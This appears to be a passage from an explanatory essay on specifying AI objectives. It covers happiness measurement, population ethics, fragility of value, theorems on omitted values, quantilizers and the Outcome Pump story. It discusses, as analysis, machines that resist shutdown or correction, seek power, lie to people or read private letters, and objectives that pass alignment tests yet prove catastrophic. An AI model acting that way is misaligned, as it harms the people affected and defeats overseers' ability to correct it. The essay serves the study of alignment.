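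Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. Relabelling that kept the answers in order could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates, but relabelling within the plausible range could reverse only about 25%. Plausible relabelling could reverse almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Bond and Lang are therefore right that ordered answers alone do not establish the direction of an effect, but evidence about how people use the scales rules out the relabellings that would reverse most of the well-supported findings about what makes people more or less happy.

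To divide a budget between creating jobs and raising incomes, however, a machine must know how much each contributes to happiness, not just the direction of the effect. These comparisons of size are much less stable. In a large American dataset with a median income of $54,000, if the steps on the happiness scale are equal, it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the unhappiness of unemployment. With plausible unequal steps, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

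People also use rating scales differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers to rate things that should look the same to everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. Some people consistently gave higher numbers or used more of the scale, and the same habits appeared in their answers about their lives. Correcting for these habits barely altered how life satisfaction varied with demographic characteristics, though it changed several results for anxiety. Correcting for both the habits and random error more than halved the measured inequality in wellbeing. A machine that directed help to people with the lowest scores would therefore give some of it to people who simply choose low numbers.

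Rounding also distorts measures of happiness. Barrington Leigh (2024) finds that some respondents use only a few of the available answers, and that education helps predict who does so. According to the paper, this has made education seem to contribute little or nothing to life satisfaction.

The meaning of a score can also change over time. If a woman answers 7 this year and 7 again five years later, her satisfaction may have stayed the same, or both her satisfaction and her idea of a 7 may have changed. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) try to tell these apart by comparing people's past answers with how satisfied they now say they were at the time. After this correction, Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, although the uncorrected scores hardly moved while the country grew richer. In a 2024 presentation of the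 work, they warned that memory errors could undermine the method, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Changes in what a score means could still seriously mislead a machine that relied on scores alone. Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction now as before the war, so such a machine would conclude that the war had done almost no harm.

### Happiness as an official target

Frey and Stutzer support measuring happiness but think governments should not try to maximise it. One of their reasons concerns adaptation. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident and one recovers her spirits much sooner. Data on happiness can show how quickly she adapted, but not whether a court should award her less money as a result.

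Their main practical argument is that Goodhart's law would apply to happiness too. Governments have reduced official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Several European countries used accounting tricks to meet the limits on debt and deficits for joining the euro. Happiness figures would be even easier to manipulate, because there are many ways to measure happiness and a government could choose whichever made it look best. People who know that their survey answers influence policy may also exaggerate their misery to attract help.

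There is good evidence that governments manipulate statistics, though it comes from statistics other than happiness. The argument that respondents would lie is more speculative. One answer among thousands will hardly affect national policy, so most people have little reason to lie. They would be more tempted if their town's funding depended on the answers of its few hundred residents, or if a campaign group told its members what to say.

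Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the European public supports AI companies through tax breaks, cheap access to land and electricity, and weaker regulation, but gets little in return. They want governments to require companies that seek subsidies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and to hold them to those predictions. Their paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* (2026), concentrates on three sources of happiness: relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature), competence (meeting challenges effectively) and autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own).

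The proposal avoids part of Frey and Stutzer's objection because it makes happiness one condition for a subsidy and does not ask governments to maximise a national total. Using several sources of happiness also fits their preference for a range of indicators, which Bond shares. He told Paul (2019), a writer at Purdue University, that people find a single summary score seductive but it is usually not the best policy.

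But the argument about incentives applies more strongly here, because a company would lose money if its measured benefits fell short. It would have reason to predict modest benefits and to favour measures it can easily influence, such as user approval as a stand-in for happiness. Even a direct question about autonomy could mislead. The Oxford Internet Institute announcement lists flattering chatbots among the threats to autonomy, yet someone whose chatbot agrees with every decision may feel more in control. Governments could reduce these problems by having an independent body choose the measures and survey both users and non-users. Where possible, that body could also give the product to a random group first and compare them with people still waiting. Even with these steps, a product could still change what people mean when they give a rating of 7.

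### Total and average happiness

Even if every person had a trustworthy happiness score, the machine would still have to combine the scores. If the number of people is fixed, maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness lead to the same choices, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The two goals differ when the machine's decisions affect how many people will exist.

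A machine that maximises total happiness can make up for low quality of life with a larger population. Ten billion people with a happiness score of 90 each have a total of 900 billion. A trillion people with a score of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of one trillion, so the machine would choose the larger population. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Maximising the average avoids that result but leads to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. If a million people are at 100, adding another million at 90 lowers the average to 95, whereas adding 10,000 people who endure torture, at −100, lowers it only to about 98. A machine choosing between these additions would create the tortured people. It could also raise the average by killing unhappy people, as Hibbard recognised.

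A total also needs a meaningful zero, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ordinary survey scales do not mark this point. On a scale from 0 to 10, three people at 4 have a higher total than one person at 10. If the neutral point is 5, the totals become −3 and 5, so the order reverses. Ranking by average gives the same order wherever zero is.

### Arrhenius's impossibility results

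A natural hope is that some better formula would avoid both conclusions. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that this always has a price. In Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the technologist Peter Eckersley applies the proofs to machines. Any complete ranking of possible populations must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or at least one of these:

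- An equal population can be worse than one of the same size with less equality and less happiness, both in total and on average.
- One population can be better than another of the same size even though each of its members is less happy than their counterpart.
- Adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- No number of new, very happy lives can make up for one person's slight fall from a life just worth living to one just below that level.

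Arrhenius also has a simpler theorem, which starts from four conditions that most people find reasonable. With illustrative numbers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some population of very happy people, say at 100, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
2. Raise everyone in it to 101 and add a huge crowd of people at 1. The original people gain and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
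3. Now put everyone at 2. If the crowd is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and far more people gain than lose.
4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.

The final population is therefore better than the first. But the first condition rules this out, because a life at 3 is still barely worth living, so the four conditions contradict one another.

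More accurate surveys would not help, because the conditions refer to higher and lower levels of happiness and to whether a life is worth living. They don't require adding scores or knowing the size of the steps between them, so a critic has to reject something else.

The simplest option is to reject the first condition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this answer into a machine while philosophers and the public disagree deeply. Another option is to deny that "better than" always carries over through a chain of comparisons. The last population can then be better than the third, and the third better than the second, without the last being better than the first. A machine with such preferences could make a series of apparent improvements and end up where it started.

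One could also limit the machine to decisions that do not affect who exists. This is reasonable for a machine that organises activities in a care home, but less so for one that allocates a health service's resources, since those decisions affect fertility and lifespan. A machine that considered only people alive today would also avoid the theorem, but it would give no weight to the happiness of anyone born later.

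### Leaving the ranking uncertain

Eckersley instead rejects the assumption that the machine must have a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. Letting the machine learn the ranking from people would not be enough, because the same theorems apply to a learned ranking that covers every pair. He proposes that machines making high-stakes decisions should have explicitly uncertain objectives.

In one version, the machine can treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must do this for at least two of the four comparisons in Arrhenius's simpler argument, because if only one were left undecided, the other three would determine it. In the other version, the machine assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one population is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100%. At least one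 condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being broken, however the designers set the probabilities.

The machine still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it could choose at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, or ask a person whenever no option is clearly ahead. It cannot combine the competing theories into one weighted score and maximise that, because the score would be another complete ranking and the contradiction would return. Asking people also has limits, because they disagree about these cases too and waiting for an answer may determine who is born.

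Eckersley suspects that uncertainty would make machines safer in another way. He conjectures that a powerful machine with a fixed, open-ended objective will almost always try to take power away from others, while one with an uncertain objective will try to take it only from those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove either claim, and the exception in the second may be large, because people who can switch the machine off threaten nearly every objective it might have, including total and average happiness.

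## What happens to a value the objective leaves out

Even if designers have chosen a definition of happiness and can measure it reliably, their objective may leave out some of the other things people care about, such as knowledge, beauty and keeping promises. How much harm an omission causes depends on what a capable machine does with the things its objective ignores.

### The fragility thesis

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. Fragility of value is the general claim that optimising a slightly wrong account of human values leads to outcomes of little or no value.

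His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but didn't dislike repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. The experience could be as good as any that a person has ever had, but this future would be dull because it would contain nothing else.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would live much like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Another mind might have every human value except the value of conscious experience. It would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although he admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims only that several omissions would be this serious, not that all would. In an essay from the same month, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy,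 boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is a product of evolution and that intelligence does not require it, so a superintelligent machine need not see endless repetition as pointless. A machine has a practical reason to explore, because it may find something better than what it has. Once further exploration is unlikely to find anything better, it has no reason to stop repeating the best thing it has found. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks that a future cut off from human values would be dull.

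### Complexity and fragility

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, responded by asking how complex and how fragile human values are. Complexity is how long a description of them has to be, and fragility is how much people lose if that description is slightly wrong. Arguments about AI often mention the two together, but neither implies the other. A telephone number is short but fragile, because one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger. A detailed photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, and thousands of them could be wrong without anyone noticing.

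Boredom shows how complex a human value can be. As MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* summarises, people do not want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game repeatedly, and changing the shade of its pixels should not make it count as a new game. The rule "never do the same thing twice" would therefore forbid breathing and allow endless recoloured copies of one game. A better rule would have to explain which differences matter. But a machine whose rule was slightly too lax might produce only a few too many similar games, which would hardly make the future worthless.

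Grace doubted that the complexity or fragility of human values was as bad a problem as people supposed. The usual examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining how a careless designer might fail. A hundred people who spent a hundred years on a detailed description might come quite close to human values, and a system that learned from examples might do better. The designer in these examples also omits an entire value, such as consciousness, which Grace compared to describing a face and forgetting to mention that it has nostrils. She suspected that other kinds of error would do much less damage.

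She also doubted the pessimistic examples because they seem to assume that a machine takes over the world suddenly, with its objective fixed for good. If AI gains influence gradually and people can keep correcting it, much depends on whether they can correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Examining the objective alone can't settle that, but mathematical models can show what happens to an omitted value if nobody intervenes.

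### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things, each with a numerical level. True utility, the value of an outcome by that person's standards, rises whenever any of these levels rises. Resources are limited, so the levels cannot all be as high as the person would like. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these things, and the machine changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as the limits allow.

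Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Because revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, the objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this objective, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same pattern eventually appears whichever two of the four goals the objective includes.

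In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a simpler example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). People value them equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither good can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a good uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The machine maximises x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure.

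Suppose the world starts with both goods at 3. This uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the machine could first use the other 4 to increase happiness. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Machine has spent the spare resources | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty falls to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
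| Beauty falls to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Beauty falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The best attainable state has both goods at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. The machine keeps trading beauty for happiness past this point. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but this still raises the machine's score because the score leaves out beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing happens to every omitted value in their model. Their argument is by contradiction:

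1. Suppose the machine has settled on a final state in which some omitted value, such as beauty, is above its minimum.
2. Reduce beauty slightly. The machine's score does not change, but some resources become available.
3. Spend those resources on happiness. The score rises.
4. The machine could therefore have scored higher, so the state was not its final state after all.

The proof applies however much people care about beauty and whatever method the machine uses, but it assumes that giving up some beauty always makes more happiness possible. This is plausible when the two compete for the same money or land. But if people needed beautiful surroundings to be happy, a machine that maximised happiness would have to preserve some beauty. Similarly, it would have to provide variety for as long as people got bored.

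How reassuring this is depends on the machine's power. A recommendation system cannot remove its users' capacity for boredom, but for a machine that could alter brains, removing it might be easier than supplying variety. Neth makes the related point that a proxy chosen because it usually accompanies what people want may stop doing so once a machine optimises for it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

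### How bad the final state is

People are not always worse off overall when the machine drives an omitted value to its minimum. If the world in Neth's example starts with both goods at 2, true utility is 4. The machine brings the world to the same final state as before, where true utility is about 4.25, so people gain slightly even though they lose all the beauty they had.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which an incomplete objective is sure to do serious harm. For any chosen level of true utility, they require the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit to be compact, meaning that it is finite in extent and includes its own boundary. This set ignores, for now, any limit on how low each good can fall. Less formally, a machine that pushes the world far enough in any direction must eventually exceed the resource limit or make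 the world worse than the chosen level.

Neth's example satisfies this condition. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however little beauty there is, so more happiness cannot compensate for an unlimited loss of beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete objective can do unlimited harm. For any level of true utility, however low, the machine will end at or below it if an omitted value can fall far enough, so the loss can outweigh any gain. In Neth's example, beauty stops at 0. If it could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, at about −95.7.

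Compactness tends to hold when each good becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to produce, as people get more of it. Neth gives a case where it fails. Suppose the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the machine maximises y. Neither good can fall below 0, so the machine ends with x at 0 and y at 5. Each unit of y displaces one unit of x but is worth twice as much, so this is also the best state for people, and leaving x out of the objective does no harm here.

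One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it is too weak to show that a machine will make things worse. His main example satisfies the condition, yet people who start with both goods at 2 end up better off. This is because beauty cannot fall below 0, whereas the theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall much further.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strong a condition, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can have a true utility below 0, every feasible state is at least that good, including states with less and less beauty without limit, so the collection of states at least that good is not compact. To show that the condition has little to do with the machine's behaviour, Neth converts x + y to a scale between 0 and 1. People still rank the states in the same order, and the machine still gives up all the beauty,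 but the compactness condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state that is best for people, at least one omitted value is above its minimum. Since the machine drives all the omitted values to their minimums, it cannot end in a best state. Neth's example meets this condition, because beauty is at 3.32 in the best state. The machine's final state is about 2.40 below the best one, and Neth points out that people should find and use the full objective if they could do so by giving up less than that difference.

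Actual Balance requires that some omitted value is above its minimum now, and that every attainable state with that value at its minimum is worse than the present. If this condition holds, the machine will eventually leave people worse off than if they had never switched it on. The condition holds when both goods start at 3, because no state without beauty scores above 4.25, and the initial state scores 6. It fails when they start at 2. An incomplete objective is therefore riskier for people who already have a fairly good balance of what they value, because they have more to lose.

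These conditions can also be applied with less precise information about value. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, so stretching the scale of true utility makes no difference, unlike in Bond and Lang's comparisons of average happiness. But none of these results can be used to predict how soon the harm will occur. As Neth acknowledges, they concern the long run, and a machine may do a lot of good before it reaches its final state.

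They also fall short of Yudkowsky's claim that almost nothing of worth would remain. In Neth's example the machine preserves nearly two thirds of the best attainable true utility, because true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and happiness keeps its value when beauty is gone. If true utility were x multiplied by y instead, it would fall to 0 from either starting point, since a world without beauty would be worth nothing however happy its people were.

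Consciousness may well multiply the other values, since pleasure and friendship seem to have little value if nobody experiences them. MacAskill (2025) discusses value as a product of factors in *Better Futures*, under the heading "Eutopia is fragile". It is less plausible that every value multiplies all the rest. A future without music would be poorer, but most people would not call it worthless. How much is lost when an objective omits a value therefore depends on how that value combines with the others, which the theorems do not specify.

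### Objectives that are almost right

So far the objective has left out an entire value, the kind of error Grace thought unrepresentative. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives much closer to human values in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train a machine, test whether its values are similar enough to people's, and release it if it passes. They call the machine's values catastrophic if increasing its optimisation pressure without limit eventually reduces expected true utility to its minimum, whatever the initial probabilities and method of optimisation.

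In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of possible states, and both people and the machine score each state from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states they can score differently. If people give no state a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows even one error. The machine only has to give the worst state a score of 1 and agree with people about every other state.

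In one example, a machine controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People would prefer both trains to go straight, since unnecessary turns cause delays. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | People's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

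The machine agrees with people about three of the four outcomes. The remaining error matters more as the optimisation pressure, which Cross and colleagues write as k, increases. In one of their models, the machine multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the probability of a train crash rises from 25% with no optimisation to 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

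A test that tolerates one error in four is less lax than it may seem. To rule out a catastrophic objective, the researchers would have to be sure that the machine scored every possible setting of the switches correctly. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 20 switches has more than a million.

The test can allow more errors if people do consider some states perfect. A catastrophic objective must then score every perfect state wrongly, as well as the worst state, because otherwise the machine could settle on a perfect one. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 states are perfect and people give at least three different scores, a catastrophic objective must contain at least 51 errors.

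The paper also covers a world that can vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Here the test tolerates small differences in score and allows larger ones in a small fraction of the states sampled. However strict the test is, some catastrophic objective can pass it. One such objective is people's own scores plus a very thin spike at the worst state, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

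These theorems show that a catastrophic objective can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues stress this and describe the objective with the spike as not particularly natural. Machine learning tends to favour simple patterns, and agreeing with people about everything except the worst possible state would be an odd thing to learn. However, this argument is hard to turn into a probability. Cross's informal account of the work, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, explains that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a pattern, and that a suitable choice of language can make catastrophe look as likely or as unlikely as one wants.

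The account also mentions a test that would exclude the worst objectives by limiting the size of the machine's largest error instead of how often it makes one. Suppose its score is never more than 0.05 away from people's score in any state. At worst, it overrates the state it chooses by 0.05 and underrates the best state by 0.05, so its choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best. Value is not fragile under errors of this kind, so the answer to Grace's question about how fragile human values are depends on whether the errors are rare or small. But nobody can check every state, and a single large error in an unchecked one would break the guarantee.

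### Naming every value but getting the trade-offs wrong

Cross and colleagues show that listing everything people care about may not be enough to solve the problem of omitted values. They consider machines whose score rises with every human value but which may trade one value for another at a different rate than people would.

Such a machine will always end in a state where it cannot increase one value without reducing another. This gives some protection because it rules out pure waste. But there can be many such states, and for each of them the authors construct an objective that leads the machine there. So even a state that people consider terrible can result from an objective that includes all their values. In their example, a restaurant's machine has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and give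 up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

In Neth's example, people value happiness and beauty equally. If the machine's objective gives happiness twice the weight of beauty, true utility ends at about 6.47, only slightly below the best possible 6.64. With three times the weight, it ends at about 6.23. The machine gives up all the beauty only when happiness has at least 19 times the weight, and true utility is then 4.25, the same as if the objective had left beauty out.

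Moderate errors do little harm here because each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, so even a machine that gives happiness more weight soon does better by keeping the remaining beauty. If one unit of beauty could always be exchanged for one unit of happiness, a machine that gave happiness just 1% more weight would give up all the beauty. Cross and colleagues accept that their result depends heavily on which combinations of values are possible. They also find that the worst outcome is reachable only in unusual cases. In Neth's example, the worst state contains neither happiness nor beauty, and no machine whose objective increases with both would choose it.

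### Revising the objective

All these results apply to a machine that pursues one fixed objective indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if people inspect the world at regular intervals and then either give the machine a new objective or switch it off.

Inspection alone does not help if the machine can be wasteful. Between inspections, it might destroy a great deal of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes that the machine reduces an omitted value only as much as it needs to in order to promote the values in its objective. People can then steadily increase true utility by including in the objective the values that currently add most to it for the resources they use, and updating the objective as the world changes.

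Suppose people in Neth's example inspect the world when happiness has reached 4 and beauty has fallen to 2. A small increase in happiness now requires giving up four times as much beauty. If they tell the machine to maximise beauty instead, it will give up a little happiness for a lot of beauty, and true utility will start to rise from 6. They should intervene again at the best state, where a small gain in one value requires an equal loss in the other, because a machine that went on maximising beauty would eventually eliminate happiness.

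When there are more than two values, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee that the process leads to the best state only if the machine also keeps every omitted value constant between inspections. They acknowledge that this is hard when many values are omitted and nobody has a full list. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not prevent them from changing its objective.

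Neth objects that people usually rely on a proxy because they cannot measure everything that matters. To revise the objective in this way, they would have to measure each value when its turn came and know how much it contributed to true utility in every state they reached. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy.

This is a serious problem for values that nobody can measure, but less so for values that the designers forgot. People might not think to list variety until a machine offers them the same wonderful afternoon for the tenth time, but they could then add it to the objective. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes work, and that using several proxies at once can help too, although all of them may miss the same thing.

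### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also discusses a less demanding method, which he calls "chill optimization". People give the machine the best proxy they can think of, watch whether life is improving, and stop the machine if life starts to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, without measuring it.

In the table for Neth's example, true utility peaks at 6.58, just after the machine has used the spare resources. Stopping there would give people nearly everything a perfect objective could have. Stopping early can help even when the final state would be better than the starting one. If both goods start at 2, the machine could first raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, bringing true utility to 6, but further optimisation would lower true utility to 4.25. A machine might instead start by sacrificing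 beauty, which would make things worse immediately. Stopping early would limit that loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. Neth notes that experiments with learned reward models have found a similar rise and fall, so the pattern is not confined to simple examples.

The main difficulty is knowing when to stop the machine. Harm may appear long after the decision that caused it. A natural disaster could make life worse while the machine is doing good, or an economic boom could hide the damage it does. Surveys may not give a clear warning either. Life satisfaction scores in wartime Ukraine, for example, were nearly unchanged. If a machine had removed people's capacity for boredom, they wouldn't complain about repetition.

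People must also be able and willing to stop. Neth points out that institutions may have legal reasons to continue with a failing measure, and that a machine may resist being switched off. He thinks it is easier to build a machine that accepts this than to construct an ideal objective for every situation. But stopping works only if people notice the problem while they still have control, which is why Grace emphasised the speed of correction.

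### Limiting optimisation pressure

Another approach is to build a machine that does not search for the highest possible score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such machines, called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with a machine meant to make money on the stock market, whose objective does not include avoiding a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable strategy even if it ruined everyone else. A quantilizer instead chooses at random from, say, the top 10% of strategies.

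Suppose an ordinary trader is equally likely to use any of 1,000 strategies, and the most profitable one would crash the market. The trader has a 0.1% chance of choosing it, while a maximiser is certain to. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the 100 most profitable strategies has a 1% chance, ten times the ordinary trader's, and it still makes more money than most traders do.

The same reasoning limits the expected harm from any omission, even one the designers don't know about. Choosing from the top tenth of a set of actions makes each action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would have been. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers for this reason. They also suggest that quantilizers might be easier to redirect after people discover an error, whereas a maximiser could try to prevent the correction.

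The strength of the guarantee depends on the set of actions the machine starts from. In the railway example, a quantilizer that treats all four outcomes as equally likely and chooses from the top half would crash the trains 50% of the time, because the crash has the highest score. If it started instead from the choices of human signallers who cause a crash once in 10,000 decisions, the risk would be at most two in 10,000. But a machine that imitates human choices may be unable to do radically better than people, which limits its use for problems people have not solved.

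Choosing from a smaller top fraction would improve the machine's results but weaken the guarantee. Small risks also accumulate. If the trading machine made 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of crashing the market, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%.

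## Missing precautions and unstated limits

An objective can include everything people want from the result and still leave out which methods a machine may use to achieve it. Suppose a machine in a care home has the objective of making the residents happy, and it reads their letters to find out what would please them. The residents become happier and never learn why. Most people would object to the method but not the result. The instruction needed a precaution that nobody thought to state, such as "do not read private letters."

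### Telling precautions from values

A missing precaution concerns the means a machine uses, while an omitted value concerns the outcome it seeks. Imagining the machine reaching the same outcome by other means shows which one is missing. If people would no longer object, as when the machine asks the residents what they like, the instruction lacked a precaution. If they would still object, the objective left out a value.

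Honesty is a harder case. Suppose the machine tells a widow that her estranged son has phoned to ask after her. He hasn't, but she is delighted. She cares about knowing the truth about her family, so the objective has left out a value. Most people would also say that the machine should not lie to her, which is a limit on its methods. Two variations separate the value from the limit:

- A newspaper misleads the widow about her pension, and the machine does not correct it. She has a false belief, but the machine has not lied.
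- The machine gets her to a history lecture by falsely promising a free lunch. She comes home knowing more than before, but the machine has lied.

The specification needs both the instruction to increase her knowledge and the precaution against lying. A machine given only the instruction could tell the lie about lunch, while the precaution alone would allow it to leave her misinformed about her pension.

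In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick calls limits on action side constraints and contrasts them with goals. A machine with the goal of minimising lies would tell one lie to prevent five, whereas a side constraint against lying would forbid that lie. Treating a precaution as a side constraint keeps the machine from giving it up for a little more happiness, as it might if the precaution were a value with too little weight. But a strict constraint can prevent a machine from acting, since a robot that may never risk breaking anything cannot even cross a room. Its designers must decide how much risk is acceptable, and they can get that wrong too.

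### The burning building

The best-known story about missing precautions comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It opens with an extract from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so carefully that no genie could twist them. Their wish for immortality limits how many days a year the wisher may be ill. Yudkowsky considers the project futile because, he writes, with some genies people can safely wish for whatever they should wish for, with others no wish is safe, and the rest are too weak or unintelligent to matter.

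His own genie is a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and therefore no malice. It contains a small time machine that resets time when an unwanted outcome occurs. The user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. The pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. Pressing the pump's regret button makes a reset almost certain, which should rule out any outcome that horrifies the user, but a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it.

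The obvious response is to repair the wish, but each repair leaves room for another bad outcome:

| Wish | An outcome that still satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Get my mother away from the building | An explosion throws her body clear |
| ... without an explosion | A collapsing wall carries her body into the street |
| ... and alive | She survives with severe brain damage |
| ... and uninjured | A firefighter rescues her and leaves a child behind |
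| ... with nobody else worse off | She runs out because a passer-by tells her, falsely, that her son is dying outside |

The repairs mix values with precautions. "Alive" describes the outcome the user wants, while "without an explosion" limits how the pump may produce it. Yudkowsky argues that the original wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. Somebody asked to rescue an old woman might help or walk away, but would not think of blowing up the building. He concludes that a safe genie would have to share all the wisher's standards of judgement, in which case the wisher would not need to make a wish. Anticipating every route would be like programming a chess computer by writing down a move for every possible position.

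### What the repairs prove

Each row of the table proves only that one wording permits a bad outcome, and no number of rows can prove that every wording does. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture all the judgements a person would make, but he thinks it would be very long. He is therefore generalising from experience. People keep finding new failures after each repair, so they should not trust a wish just because they have run out of objections to it.

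A critic could reply that the remaining failures also become less and less likely. Whether they matter depends on how strongly the pump favours extreme outcomes. Suppose that without the pump, there is a 10% chance that firefighters carry the mother 30 metres away and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside. The user could set the pump in either of these ways:

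- **Accept any outcome in which she is at least 20 metres away.** The pump resets time if she stays inside, but it treats a rescue and an explosion equally. A rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as an explosion, so the wish is fairly safe.
- **Favour distance.** Suppose each extra 10 metres makes the pump ten times as likely to keep an outcome. An explosion throws her 70 metres further than a rescue would take her, so the pump is ten million times as likely to keep it. This outweighs its rarity and makes an explosion about 1,000 times as likely as a rescue.

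Neither wish mentions explosions, but the first is safer for the same reason a quantilizer is safer than a maximiser. It stays close to what usually happens, and most ways people leave burning buildings are acceptable. This does not help with a goal that nobody has achieved by ordinary means, such as making everyone on Earth happy, because the pump may have no route that is both likely and acceptable.

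The pump also differs from an AI system trained on human language, which has plenty of information about what people mean when they ask for a rescue. The essay's argument is about how much a safe objective has to contain. It does not show that a machine would be unable to learn that content, or would ignore it after learning it.

### The qualification problem

*value is complex and fragile*, an online retelling of the story, compares missing precautions to the instructions that recipes leave out. Nobody teaching someone to make a cake adds, "Don't use squid. Don't use gamma radiation. Don't use Toyotas." AI researchers had run into a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to describe everyday actions in formal logic.

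Nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed, so a program that had to prove every condition before acting would never act. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper he gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, the boat must not leak, the river must not be frozen, and so on.

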